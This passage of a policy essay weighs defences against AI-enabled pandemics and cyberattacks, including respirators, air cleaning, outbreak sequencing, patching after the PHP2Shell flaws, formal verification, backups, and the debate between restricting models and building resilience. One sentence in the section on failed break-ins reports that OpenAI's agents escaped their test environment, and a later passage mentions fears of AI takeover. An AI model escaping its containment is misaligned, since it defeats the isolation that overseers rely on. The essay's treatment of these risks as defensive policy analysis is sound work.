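This standard is looser than it sounds, because particles arrive at random. If workers inhale one on average, about 63% inhale at least one. Poor fit also matters more than a typical factor of 200 suggests. If half of the sick wear masks with a factor of 2,000 and half wear masks with a factor of 20, the geometric mean, the kind of average that Patel and colleagues use, is still 200. But the badly fitting masks let out so much that the group sheds as if everyone had a factor of 40, and the hospital would have to clean its air 12.5 times an hour. On the other hand, the imagined disease is deliberately extreme, and according to the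 report, such a germ may not be possible. The same equipment would have a much larger safety margin against influenza.

The cost of providing respirators depends on who gets them. Patel and colleagues count about 16 million American workers who keep food, water, power and similar services running. Respirators for all of them would cost the government $400 million if it bought them over three to five years, or $800 million if it bought them within one year, because manufacturers would have to expand quickly. Other counts of essential workers range from 12 million to 50 million. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* uses the highest count and estimates that a reusable respirator costs around $3 per worker per year, or $150 million a year for all 50 million.

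Disposable respirators would run out quickly. The American national stockpile had almost no N95s in early 2020. By 2022 it had about 540 million, which would last less than 11 days if 50 million workers each used one a day. The National Academies' *Reusable Elastomeric Respirators in Health Care* (2019) describes a model of a severe pandemic in which health workers would need either more than six million disposable respirators per million residents or slightly more than 10,000 reusable ones.

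The Federation of American Scientists proposes storing the respirators, each about the size of a large coffee mug, at workplaces. This would remove most of the delay in handing them out, and workers could also use them during wildfires or influenza outbreaks. But the government would have to check thousands of scattered caches, and local inspection failed in the American fallout shelters.

### When would masks stop an epidemic?

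Protecting 16 million workers keeps services running but hardly slows the disease, because they make up only 5% of the population. Patel and colleagues assume that everyone else avoids contact outside the household until a vaccine arrives. If people have to keep meeting, a country needs masks for most of its population.

A simple calculation shows how many. Let *R* be the reproduction number, the average number of people each sick person infects when nobody has protection. Masks block a share *e* of particles in each direction, and a share *c* of people wear them. Assume that people mix at random, that the disease spreads only through the air, and that wearers keep their masks on for every contact. The average sick person then gives off 1 − *ec* of what he otherwise would, and the average contact breathes in 1 − *ec* of what reaches him. Transmission falls to (1 − *ec*)² of its original level,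 so the epidemic shrinks if

*R* × (1 − *ec*)² < 1, or *ec* > 1 − 1/√*R*

| Reproduction number | *ec* must exceed | Share of people who must wear a 90% mask | Share who must wear a 60% mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.42 | 47% | 70% |
| 6 | 0.59 | 66% | 99% |
| 15 (about as contagious as measles) | 0.74 | 82% | impossible |

A respirator reduces transmission whether the infected person or the person they meet wears it, so fewer than half of people need a good one to stop a disease with a reproduction number of 3. For the United States, that would be about 160 million respirators, or $4 billion at $25 each.

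Low readiness can undo the protection masks offer. Suppose the government has bought 90% effective masks for 80% of the population. If every mask works and people always wear them, the reproduction number falls from 3 to about 0.24, and the epidemic collapses. If only 80% of the masks still work, and people wear them for 70% of their contacts, effective coverage is 45%. The reproduction number is then 1.07, and the epidemic keeps growing. To stop it under these conditions, the government would need masks for 84% of people, at a cost of about $7 billion. If the reproduction number started at 6 instead of 3, even masks for the entire population wouldn't be enough.

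It may be optimistic to expect people to wear masks for 70% of contacts. In a trial across 600 villages in Bangladesh, free masks and persistent promotion raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42%, and confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 infections fell by about a tenth. Snyder-Beattie expects people to take much more care if infection means certain death. That is plausible, but many people exposed to anthrax in 2001 didn't finish their antibiotics.

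Distributing masks late is just as damaging. Suppose 10,000 people have recently caught the disease when officials raise the alarm, and the number doubles every three days. If masks arrive immediately and cut the reproduction number to 0.9, each current case leads to nine more before the epidemic dies out, for a total of 100,000. If they take two weeks to arrive, the epidemic has grown 25-fold, and the total is 2.5 million. Better masks that cut the reproduction number to 0.5 would reduce that total to about 500,000, even after the same delay.

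The calculation also leaves out the home, where people eat and sleep without masks. If a third of transmission happens there and the reproduction number is 3, each case still infects about one person at home, and masks elsewhere can't bring the total below one. This estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, since a household soon runs out of people to infect. Even so, a mask program also needs a way to separate the sick from their families, or cleaner air at home.

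### Cleaner air

Filters and germicidal lamps work without people having to remember anything, so they are already running when the first infected person walks in, before anyone has recognized the disease. Engineers measure their effect in equivalent air changes per hour. One equivalent air change per hour removes or disables about 63% of the airborne germs in a room within an hour, two about 86%, and three about 95%.

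Portable filters are the cheapest option. In tests that Patel and colleagues cite, a homemade unit costing roughly $70 delivered about 1,200 cubic meters of clean air an hour. Ten million such units would cost $500 million to $1 billion and provide 2.5 air changes an hour in the workplaces of all 16 million vital workers. In an emergency, buildings might also use triethylene glycol, whose vapor kills airborne germs. American industry already makes it in large quantities, but Snyder-Beattie wants more research on its safety and effectiveness.

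Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC) can disinfect the air while people are in the room. Protein absorbs this light so strongly that it hardly gets through the outer layer of skin or the tear film over the eye, but it still destroys airborne viruses and bacteria, which are much smaller. Columbia University reports that lamps in an occupied room reduced infectious airborne virus by 99.8%. That figure is for virus in the air rather than infections, and people may still infect each other at close range before the light has had time to work.

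Results have been less impressive in trials that count infections. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* reports a randomized trial of germicidal ultraviolet lamps in the common areas of four Australian care homes. The researchers recorded 596 infections and found no significant difference in the infection rate with and without the lamps within the study's cycles. When they modeled the whole period, they estimated that the lamps reduced infections by 12.2%. If transmission fell by the same proportion, a reproduction number of 3 would drop only to about 2.6. But the lamps didn't cover the residents' own rooms, so lamps throughout a building might do better.

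*The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen et al., 2026) reports a Danish trial that followed 635 residents of 12 care homes. It won't settle whether far-UVC prevents infections, because only two homes had lamps and the researchers didn't assign them at random. UV Medico, which sells the lamps, is one of the institutions behind the study. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau et al., 2026) describes a planned French trial that could be more informative, because it would randomize nursing homes and have each home spend time both with and without ultraviolet devices.

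Some evidence suggests that air movement may help limit transmission. CIDRAP's *Hotel experiment suggests air mixing can help curb flu transmission* describes a study in which people with influenza shared hotel space with healthy volunteers, none of whom caught it. The researchers thought that rapid air mixing might have helped, but a lack of coughing and the volunteers' existing immunity might have helped too.

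Equipment that cleans indoor air could pay for itself in ordinary years by preventing common infections, which would solve the maintenance problem that ruined many shelters and stockpiles. GCSP's paper estimates that these infections cost about $2,000 per American worker per year. If far-UVC lamps prevented 12% of that cost, they would save $240 per worker per year. At the paper's 2022 prices, the lamps cost $10,000 to $20,000 a year per 100 square meters, or $1,000 to $2,000 per worker in a crowded office. They would therefore have to become several times cheaper or more effective before employers bought them to save money. Filters might already be worth buying if they worked as well as the lamps.

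### Finding an outbreak early

Most tests look for a particular germ, so they can miss a new one. Metagenomic sequencing reads the genetic fragments in a sample without targeting a particular germ. Software then searches for unfamiliar sequences that become more common over time, as a new germ's would in a growing outbreak.

Patel and colleagues designed two such systems for a disease that spreads for months without symptoms. One sequences nasal swabs from 10,000 people a day for about $129 million a year. The other sequences aircraft wastewater from ten major airports for about $131 million a year. These are rough estimates, and the report's summary and main text give different figures for how much sequencing each system needs. The airport system would probably find a disease sooner if it came from abroad, and the swab system if it started at home.

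Their goal is to detect the disease before 1% of the population, or 3.4 million Americans, has caught it. In this scenario, infection is always fatal without treatment, and infections double every 1.6 days, so half the population would have the disease nine days after it reached 1%. An alarm that late could save the country only if respirators were already within reach and officials acted almost immediately. For a disease that doubles every three days, Snyder-Beattie aims for detection when 0.1% of the population is infected, which would leave about a month before half the population had caught it. He thinks initial programs could achieve this by the end of 2027 for less than $100 million a year.

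Officials would also have to believe the alarm. Sequencing can show that something new is spreading, but not how dangerous it is. A president might have to close most workplaces because of a germ that hadn't visibly hurt anyone, and would be slower to do so again after a false alarm. Paying to study suspicious sequences quickly may therefore matter as much as paying to find them.

Existing systems are more modest. The United States has national programs that test wastewater and arriving travelers, mostly for known diseases. In January 2025 Britain announced a program to sequence samples from hospital patients with severe respiratory infections. The program could catch a new disease that makes people sick quickly, but if a disease caused no symptoms for months, the program would detect it too late.

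### Vaccines and drugs

Masks and filters mainly slow an epidemic until a vaccine is ready, which could end it. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine was authorized 326 days after the virus's genome was published. Since 2022, the United States has aimed to have a vaccine in 100 days and enough for everyone 30 days later.

That is still slow compared with an epidemic. GCSP's paper notes that 100 days after scientists sequenced the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, it had infected a quarter of the United States. In the fast-spreading scenario of Patel and colleagues, infections double every 3.43 days even under a strict lockdown. Starting from one case among 16 million vital workers, half of them have caught the disease after

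3.43 × log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 79 days

The vaccine arrives on day 130. To last until then, the country would have to lengthen the doubling time from 3.4 days to about 5.7. That is much easier than stopping the spread, so imperfect masks and filters could be enough if the vaccine program kept to its schedule. If the attacker infected many people at the start, the country would have less time.

Vaccines may arrive later than scheduled. Researchers still have no HIV vaccine after four decades of work. Factories and delivery firms also need healthy workers, so their staff should be among the first to get respirators. In August 2025, the American health department canceled 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. The fastest COVID-19 vaccines used mRNA technology.

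Antibiotics and antiviral drugs could arrive sooner, since some already in use work against several related germs. For a bacterial disease that existing antibiotics can treat, a stockpile of them might save more lives than masks would. But a government can't count on existing drugs working against an unknown threat.

### What money could buy within a year

Most of the RAND plan consists of things a government could order now.

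| Defense | Who or what it covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | 16 million vital workers | $400–800 million |
| Portable air filters | Their workplaces | $500 million–1 billion |
| Nasal swab sequencing | 10,000 people a day | $129 million a year |
| Wastewater sequencing | Ten major airports | $131 million a year |

Patel and colleagues think a country could have all four within a year at the higher prices, for $1.8 billion plus $260 million a year. Their estimate leaves out storage, replacement and fit testing. The respirators and filters alone would cost nearly twice the American stockpile's regular budget for 2024, but that is small compared with the cost of a pandemic. A year is three times the four months that defenders can safely count on after a new capability appears, so a government that waits for the capability before placing its orders will probably be too late.

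There are reasons to discount these estimates. Patel and colleagues assume that officials respond immediately and that everyone complies. Open Philanthropy helped pay for their report and also employed Snyder-Beattie, so the two plans' agreement isn't independent confirmation. Neither plan has been fully tested. The RAND report proposes giving some isolated military bases respirators, air cleaning and strict rules, then comparing their rates of ordinary colds and influenza with those of similar bases. If the defenses failed this test, they would need more work, but success against influenza wouldn't guarantee success against a more contagious pathogen.

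Snyder-Beattie's team thinks the plan's four pillars could reduce the worst biological risks by at least half, according to the podcast 80,000 Hours. A reduction of exactly half would offset a leak that doubled the risk, but offsetting a leak that multiplied it by seven would take a reduction of 86%.

### What gets past these defenses

Anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, so a mask protects only its wearer, and only if they have it on during the release. In a secret attack, the first warning may be patients with symptoms, days after victims breathed in the spores. Air filters that run all the time could reduce the dose indoors. After exposure, victims depend on getting antibiotics quickly, and respirators are useful mainly to the people who clean up.

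Masks also do little against diseases that spread through food, water, insects or sex. Nasal swabs could miss these diseases, and detecting them might require samples of blood or municipal sewage.

Essential workers may stay home even if their protective equipment works. A US government plan cited by the Federation of American Scientists projects absences of up to 40% in an extreme pandemic. Some workers would be sick, but others would be caring for relatives or afraid of bringing the disease home. Giving their families respirators would probably keep more of them at work, but would require buying several times as many.

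An attack on crops or livestock would bypass all of this equipment. Foot-and-mouth disease hardly ever infects people, but a natural outbreak in Britain in 2001 cost the country about £8 billion, and the authorities slaughtered more than six million animals. Veterinary inspection, animal vaccines, varied crops and food reserves protect against such an attack, but none of the four items in the RAND plan does.

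The hardest case is an organism that survives in soil or dust, because people could catch it without meeting anyone. Biologists have warned about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes made from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognize. If such an organism spread through the environment, people would need filtered rooms to eat and sleep in, and perhaps more than a half-face respirator outdoors. Snyder-Beattie notes that Swiss and Finnish shelters might protect their occupants while the food lasted, but have room for only about 0.2% of the world's population. He hopes a guidebook could teach ordinary people to turn a building into a clean room within two weeks, using household insulation as a filter and a furnace fan to keep outside air from leaking in. He calls the idea speculative. Patel and colleagues recommend building and testing prototype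 clean rooms for this scenario, because researchers still have to answer basic questions about how well such rooms and protective suits would work.

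## How far could hardening contain AI-assisted cyberattacks?

Once a programmer fixes a software flaw, the fix can be copied to every user at almost no cost. Respirators and clean rooms, by contrast, protect only the people who use them, so covering twice as many people means buying twice as much equipment.

But someone still has to install the fix on each machine, which costs money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fix costs $100,000 to write and ten million servers need it. That is one cent per server. If an administrator paid $60 an hour spends 15 minutes installing it on each server, installation costs $15 per server, or $150 million in total. Automatic updates avoid most of that cost, but many organizations turn them off for important systems because an update can break something.

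Copying helps attackers too. An army has to destroy shelters one by one, but an exploit written for one server may work on thousands of others because they run the same flawed program.

### From discovery to installation

The programming language PHP runs up to 70% of the world's websites, according to CBS News' *What to know about the PHP bug*. In 2026 researchers at the security startup Calif found two flaws in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell, that let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. Forlini (2026) reports in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model played a key role in the discovery.

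Most of the times given below come from *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) by CrowdSec, which makes software that filters out malicious web traffic. The date of the first exploitation attempts comes from Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026). The counts from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, come from Constantin's *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (2026).

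| Date and time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | First attempts to exploit the flaws |
| October 20 | Details and sample attack code leak |
| October 21, 10:13 | CrowdSec releases a rule that blocks the known attacks |
| October 21, 13:34 | The flaws enter the public catalog |
| October 21, 14:00 | PHP's developers release the fix |
| Within two hours of the announcement | Cloudflare has seen hundreds of thousands of attempts |
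| October 22 | Cloudflare has seen millions |

The attempts on October 17 came three days before the details leaked, so someone had probably found the flaws independently or heard about them early, and defenders had no head start against that person.

Yet the millions of attempts led to almost no known break-ins. On October 22, officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan said they hadn't seen a successful attempt, and four days later CrowdSec knew of no publicly confirmed case. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that some attackers eventually exploited the flaws. The security analyst Adrian Sanabria had seen evidence of this only on honeypots, decoy servers that researchers set up to attract attacks.

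The main reason was that the flaws were hard to use. Public attack code didn't work against a default PHP installation, and half of the 1,187 addresses that CrowdSec recorded sent only one request. But skilled people could do it. One researcher told CNBC that his team had built a working exploit in less than a day, and Sanabria notes that two security firms had working exploits and kept them private.

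Attackers were ready to use any of these that leaked, so PHP's users couldn't have counted on the extra days they got. On October 22, 405 new addresses appeared on CrowdSec's network within five hours, and 72% of them had recently attacked React2Shell, an earlier flaw in other web software. Someone had apparently switched an existing fleet of machines to the new target. With React2Shell, the number of attacking addresses grew 27-fold between the second and sixth days.

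Organizations usually take much longer than a few days to install fixes. According to Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, they took about 55 days after a fix was available to deal with half of the flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and about 8% were still open after a year. Scans for such flaws typically began within five days of publication. Fixing 92% of the exposed machines offsets a 12.5-fold increase in attacks, but an organization that takes a year to do so is much less protected for most of that year. The figures predate the strongest AI models, which may have sped up repairs. PHP2Shell also got unusual attention, and governments and companies worked through the night to install the fix, according to ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026).

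Machines running PHP 8.1 or older have no official fix to install, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*. Sanabria points out that PHP also runs inside old routers, storage devices and office equipment, whose owners may not know it's there. He considers these devices a low risk as long as strangers can't reach them over a network. Even a patched server can remain vulnerable, because PHP processes already running keep using the old code until someone restarts them.

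A filter like CrowdSec's can partly protect a server that hasn't received the official fix, including one that never will. CrowdSec's rule was available nearly four hours before the fix. But a filter recognizes known methods of attack, so a new variation might get past it, while a correct fix removes the flaw.

### Giving defenders a head start

OpenAI published the policy blueprint *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* on the same day that PHP's developers released their fix. It describes a "defender's window", a brief period in which advances in AI can give defenders a significant but possibly temporary advantage. The blueprint calls for governments to require AI developers, model hosts, and users to secure the systems they control, and to help modernize defenses. It lists underfunded maintenance and recovery among decades-old problems.

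OpenAI had already begun giving its strongest cyber models only to trusted defenders. In *The Defender's Window* in August, its president, Greg Brockman, urged organizations to strengthen their defenses before open-weight models caught up. OpenAI's tool Codex Security had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 critical or high-severity flaws within about six months of its first private tests, according to *Principles for Balancing AI Cyber Capabilities and Risks*, a summary of OpenAI's work. That figure comes from the company that sells the tool, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws would have gone unfixed without Codex Security.

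OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* gives more detail about a security sprint on the company's own systems, which involved more than 250 people. AI agents searched for flaws, tried to reproduce them, and wrote the repairs. The results show where work piles up once finding flaws becomes cheap:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove duplicates | 37% of findings repeated other findings |
| Reproduce the flaw in a running system | 19.5% of findings reproduced |
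| Find the team responsible | Teams accepted 90.6% of assignments |
| Install the repair | Engineers rolled back 0.53% of fixes |

Follow-up checks also found that some repairs had entered the code but hadn't yet reached all the machines that needed them. This happened at a wealthy software company that was treating the work as an emergency and had its own source code, testing systems and AI models. OpenAI published percentages without the total number of flaws, so outsiders can't tell how many remain.

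Brockman describes the same imbalance on a small scale. He asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website, which has only simple static pages. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, though many probably weren't exploitable on their own. It then took about an hour to fix them, partly by moving the site to another host. A hospital couldn't let an agent move its patient records to another host in an afternoon.

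Defenders may also fix most of a program's flaws without reducing the risk much. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each one. He will almost certainly find at least one. If defenders fix 90, he still has an 89% chance of finding one of the remaining ten. If they fix 99, his chance falls to 20%. Early access therefore helps most when defenders can search a program nearly completely before attackers get an equally good model, or when an attack requires exploiting several flaws in a row.

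### Proving that a flaw can't exist

Defenders can sometimes use formal verification to rule out a whole class of flaws instead of searching for them individually. They write an exact statement of what a program must or must not do, then prove mathematically that the code satisfies it. A separate program checks every step of the proof. The proof covers every input within its stated limits, not just the inputs someone tried in testing.

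Until recently, formal verification was too slow for most software. Experts needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the small core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that its Claude model, in a project with its partner Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found. A library is code that many programs share, and OpenAI cites an estimate that open-source code makes up 70% to 90% of modern software, so one proof can benefit many users.

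These proofs are the closest thing in this field to permanent protection. If a proof rules out memory errors, no attacker can cause one under the conditions it covers, however good their AI model is. The protection lasts until the code changes. Programmers then need a new proof, though a computer can check it automatically.

Each proof holds only under its stated conditions. One of them, for a library for RISC-V chips, shows that certain single-threaded test programs (ones that do one thing at a time) built from the library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that do several things at once, or other kinds of mistakes, such as letting the wrong person open a file. More generally, a proof can be correct while its exact statement leaves out something that users need. A proof also can't stop an employee from giving away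 a password or protect someone who keeps running an older version of the library.

Verification should probably start with code that handles data from strangers, such as software that opens images, unpacks files or reads network traffic. At least one of October's two flaws was a memory bug, which a memory-safety proof for the relevant part of PHP would have ruled out. For old industrial systems whose makers no longer exist, the source code may no longer be available to verify.

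### The cost of haste

Defenders can also cause damage themselves by shutting down services as a precaution. When PHP2Shell became public, Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and European government agencies took down websites, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell*. Such a shutdown is better than a break-in, but it may make little difference to a customer who needs to pay a bill that day.

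A series of outages in November 2026 drew attention to this problem. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press article (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), lists failures at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. A fault at the Federal Aviation Administration also stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI wasn't the cause.

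The NSA outage has the clearest connection to urgent patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some NSA systems had failed to come back up after patching that followed the PHP alert. The agency said only that the network went down during scheduled routine maintenance. On the same day, the American cyber agency CISA urged organizations to install a fix for another flaw that Calif had found with AI, this one in the Java programming language.

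An organization that tests a patch before installing it lowers the risk of an outage but leaves the flaw open for longer. Testing is worthwhile if

reduction in outage risk × cost of outage > risk of break-in while testing × cost of break-in

Suppose a week of testing cuts the chance of an outage from 2% to 0.5%, and an outage would cost $1 million. Testing then saves an average of $15,000. If a break-in would cost $5 million, the testing is worthwhile only if the chance of a break-in that week is below 0.3%. The chance might be higher than that for a public web server during a rush like October's, and far lower for a machine that only a few employees can reach.

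Installing an update in stages can reduce both risks. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. If it had started with 1% of the machines and noticed the fault just as quickly, about 85,000 would have crashed. Even when a flaw is urgent, that protection is usually worth a delay of an hour or two.

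AI may bring many more urgent updates, so even a low failure rate will matter. At OpenAI's rollback rate, an organization that installs 200 fixes a year would have to reverse about one a year. A small utility without test systems would probably have a higher failure rate.

### Would wider access help defenders more?

The security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that restricting strong cyber models makes everyone less safe. He wants companies to make their best closed models widely available while monitoring for abuse, and he wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models too.

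Saxe argues that defenders benefit from outnumbering attackers, having more of the chips that run AI, and being able to check software before releasing it. This is persuasive for software companies, which can search their own code for flaws before anyone else sees it. But most organizations run software that someone else wrote, so they have to wait for the developer to fix it. Defenders' greater numbers also help less than they seem to, because an attacker can choose the weakest defender.

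He also argues that AI adds less to attackers' abilities because a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organization it wants. If so, the best attackers may gain little. But a leak can turn people who couldn't break into anything into capable attackers, and the increase in attempts would come from them.

Saxe also assumes that restrictions on closed models mostly miss attackers, who can alter open-weight models and would rather avoid a service that monitors them. This is partly right, but Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code in 2025 despite the monitoring, and a restriction that only delays attackers can still help defenders. He could reply that vetting also keeps out many legitimate defenders.

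As evidence, Saxe points out that attackers have had AI tools for deceiving people for several years without transforming their operations. Reports from companies and Britain's cyber agency mostly describe AI improving familiar tactics. But Saxe was writing on July 1, less than three months after April's unusually capable models appeared, which was too early to judge their effect. The lack of mass break-ins in October gives his view some support, though much of the reason for it was that those flaws were hard to exploit.

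He supports open weights because he fears that if American companies stop competing, democracies could end up running most of their AI on models that China's government indirectly controls, including models that execute commands on their servers. He thinks this risk far outweighs the help that open American models would give attackers. The concern is serious, but he doesn't estimate either risk. American companies could also compete by publishing models that are good at most work but comparatively weak at writing exploits.

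The strongest objection to relying on hardening is that some organizations can't use better tools. Hospitals, school districts and water utilities often lack the staff to run advanced cyber models, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders*. OpenAI plans to reach them partly through outside security providers. But an intruder who takes over a provider may be able to reach all of its customers, and TechInformed cites a report in which abuse of remote management tools was the largest threat to customers' computers.

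WannaCry, malicious software that spread in May 2017, disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other trusts in England's health service, even though Microsoft had released a fix for most Windows computers 59 days earlier. All the infected organizations were running unpatched or unsupported systems. Industrial equipment can be even harder to patch. A utility may use the same controller for decades, be able to update it only during a plant shutdown, and need the manufacturer's approval first.

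An example with invented numbers shows how Saxe and his critics could both be right. Suppose cyberattacks cost a country $100 million a year, with $80 million of the losses at organizations that have security staff and $20 million at those that don't, such as small hospitals and water utilities. Wide access to AI doubles the number of attacks on everyone, but the organizations with security staff use it to stop 80% of the attacks that would have succeeded. Their losses fall to $32 million, while the others' losses double to $40 million, so the total falls by 28%. If attacks rose by a factor of more than about 2.8, the total would rise too.

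The result depends on whether help reaches organizations without security staff. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to such help in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, mainly as subsidized access to its own models and products, training and technical support. That could help a utility find its exposed machines, but it won't replace a controller that has no patch, and the subsidized access is planned to last only six months. Saxe recommends measures that are useful with or without wider access: requiring a second proof of identity at login, taking administrators' login pages off the public internet, removing unneeded permissions and dividing up networks. Like respirators, most of these work against many threats.

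### When the break-in succeeds

An organization that can't patch a machine can still limit what an intruder does with it. The simplest way is to disconnect the machine from the internet. Another is to divide the network, for example by separating office computers from those that control pumps or store patient records.

Several barriers in a row can work well, but a more capable attacker is more likely to get past each one. If each of three independent barriers stops half of intruders, one in eight gets through. If AI raises the chance of passing each barrier to 80%, about half get through. Isolation can also fail, as it did in July when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment.

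Backups and manual operation help even after every barrier has failed. Past attacks show how much difference they can make.

| Attack | What kept work going | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, 2015 | Crews switched the power back on by hand | Within about six hours |
| Maersk, shipping, 2017 | Manual work and one surviving copy of a crucial database | Rebuilt most systems in ten days |
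| Norsk Hydro, aluminum, 2019 | Manual operation, then backups | Weeks for the worst-hit plants |
| Irish health service, 2021 | Paper records, then a free decryption key | About four months |

The attack destroyed every connected copy of the database that controlled who could use Maersk's network. One copy survived by luck, because a power cut had taken its server in Ghana offline. A deliberate offline backup would also have preserved the database. The attack still cost the company $250 million to $300 million.

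The Irish case shows that getting data back is only part of recovering from an attack. Within a week, the criminals handed over a key to unlock the files, but staff still needed months to clean and restore thousands of servers. Organizations therefore need to practice rebuilding their systems and have clean machines on which to do it. They also need to test their backups, which may otherwise fail when needed.

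Suppose a plant without preparations would stop completely for 30 days after an attack. With good backups and manual procedures, it would recover in ten days and work at 60% of its normal rate until then, losing the equivalent of four days' output instead of 30. This reduces the loss by 87% whichever flaw the attacker used, enough to offset a leak that multiplies successful attacks by about 7.5. But backups can't undo the theft of medical records or other secrets, and an attacker with time to explore may destroy the backups first if they are connected to the network.

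Manual operation can also be dangerous. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimates that ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up files and demand payment, killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients in American hospitals from 2016 to 2021. The hospitals stayed open, but doctors working from paper can miss a test result or a drug allergy.

The Ukrainian crews could restore power quickly because their equipment still had hand controls and they knew how to use them. Norsk Hydro relied partly on older workers who remembered how things were done before computers. A utility that wants the same protection in 2030 will have to keep some manual controls when it modernizes and pay younger workers to practice with them.

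## Should policy put restriction or hardening first?

Officials facing a new danger tend to choose restrictions because a government needs only a day to order a company to withhold a model, while teaching a utility's staff to run equipment by hand takes years. Whether restrictions should be the main policy or only a way to gain time depends on how long they last and how good the defenses can become.

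### Keeping dangerous models from attackers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make an unusually explicit case for restriction. They expect that if AI hackers and virologists become widely available, terrorists and other "rogue actors" will find it much easier to cause a catastrophe. They also think attackers have the advantage in some fields, including biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure, so giving defenders the same AI wouldn't restore the balance. They therefore want governments to track advanced chips, companies to guard the weights of dangerous models, and developers to build in safeguards against misuse.

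Toner accepts most of their premises. She agrees that AI could make massively harmful attacks easier, that enough people would attempt them, and that a single success could kill thousands or millions. But she thinks lasting control would be invasive and ineffective, so she would accept short delays and use them to prepare. For example, infrastructure operators could learn about AI-driven attacks and rework their security, and software makers could build the newest AI abilities into defensive tools before attackers get those abilities.

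Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely. But in the April 2025 version of their paper, they accept that nonproliferation isn't a permanent solution and would buy time for resilience. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much intrusion each extra month of delay justifies. Toner suspects that many other advocates of nonproliferation want a delay of only a year or two, and that they worry at least as much about AI systems taking over as about terrorists.

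The main weakness of her plan is that the delay may be too short. She concedes that she doesn't like "our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. Even a single threat could be too much for a government that plans its stockpile purchases three years ahead.

### Making resilience the main policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that governments should reject nonproliferation and center their policy on resilience. If a country's safety depends on keeping models from attackers, a single theft or a cheaper training method could undo it. Restrictions would also leave fewer companies making models, so more applications would share the same weaknesses, much as the many machines running Windows in the 2000s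 shared weaknesses that let computer worms spread.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object on moral grounds that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They don't accept a small chance of an enormous catastrophe as reason enough. They argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating that chance, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

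*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a May 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, responds to Derek Thompson's argument that AI's unpredictable dangers justify extraordinary government action. The essay calls an intervention more extraordinary if it restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens companies instead of attackers, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. It doesn't oppose every delay. It describes voluntary testing before release as fairly mild and chip export controls as modest, and it acknowledges that limiting access might help in the short run. But it predicts that restrictions will gain a few months at most.

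Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence comes from software. Automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed unaided people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders still gained, partly because they had better access to the systems they were testing. The two admit that the early internet was rougher, with 15-year-olds taking down major websites. The comparison is much less reassuring for biology, because a company can attack its own program millions of times before releasing it, but nobody can test and patch the human body that way.

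Several of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals for biology, such as screening DNA orders and tracking access to dangerous materials, are restrictions too, so their plan partly just moves the restriction from AI models to materials. Restricting materials does have the advantage of also hindering attackers who don't use AI.

They acknowledge that governments have neglected resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, and they think the American government is bad at all three. The record of shelters and stockpiles supports this view. It also weakens their case for relying mainly on resilience, because the government would have to get better at these things before the plan could work.

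### Speeding up defense, or adding a layer

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants inventors to develop defensive technology faster. In his 2023 essay *My Techno-Optimism*, he favors cleaner indoor air, better vaccines, secure software and similar tools that protect people without giving a central authority power over them. He believes people can influence which technologies arrive first, and that a society with strong defenses has less need for a powerful state.

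Such inventions still have to reach the people who need them, and Buterin doesn't rely on them entirely. In a 2025 follow-up, he suggested that governments might need, as a last resort, the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. That would be far more drastic than the short delays Toner supports.

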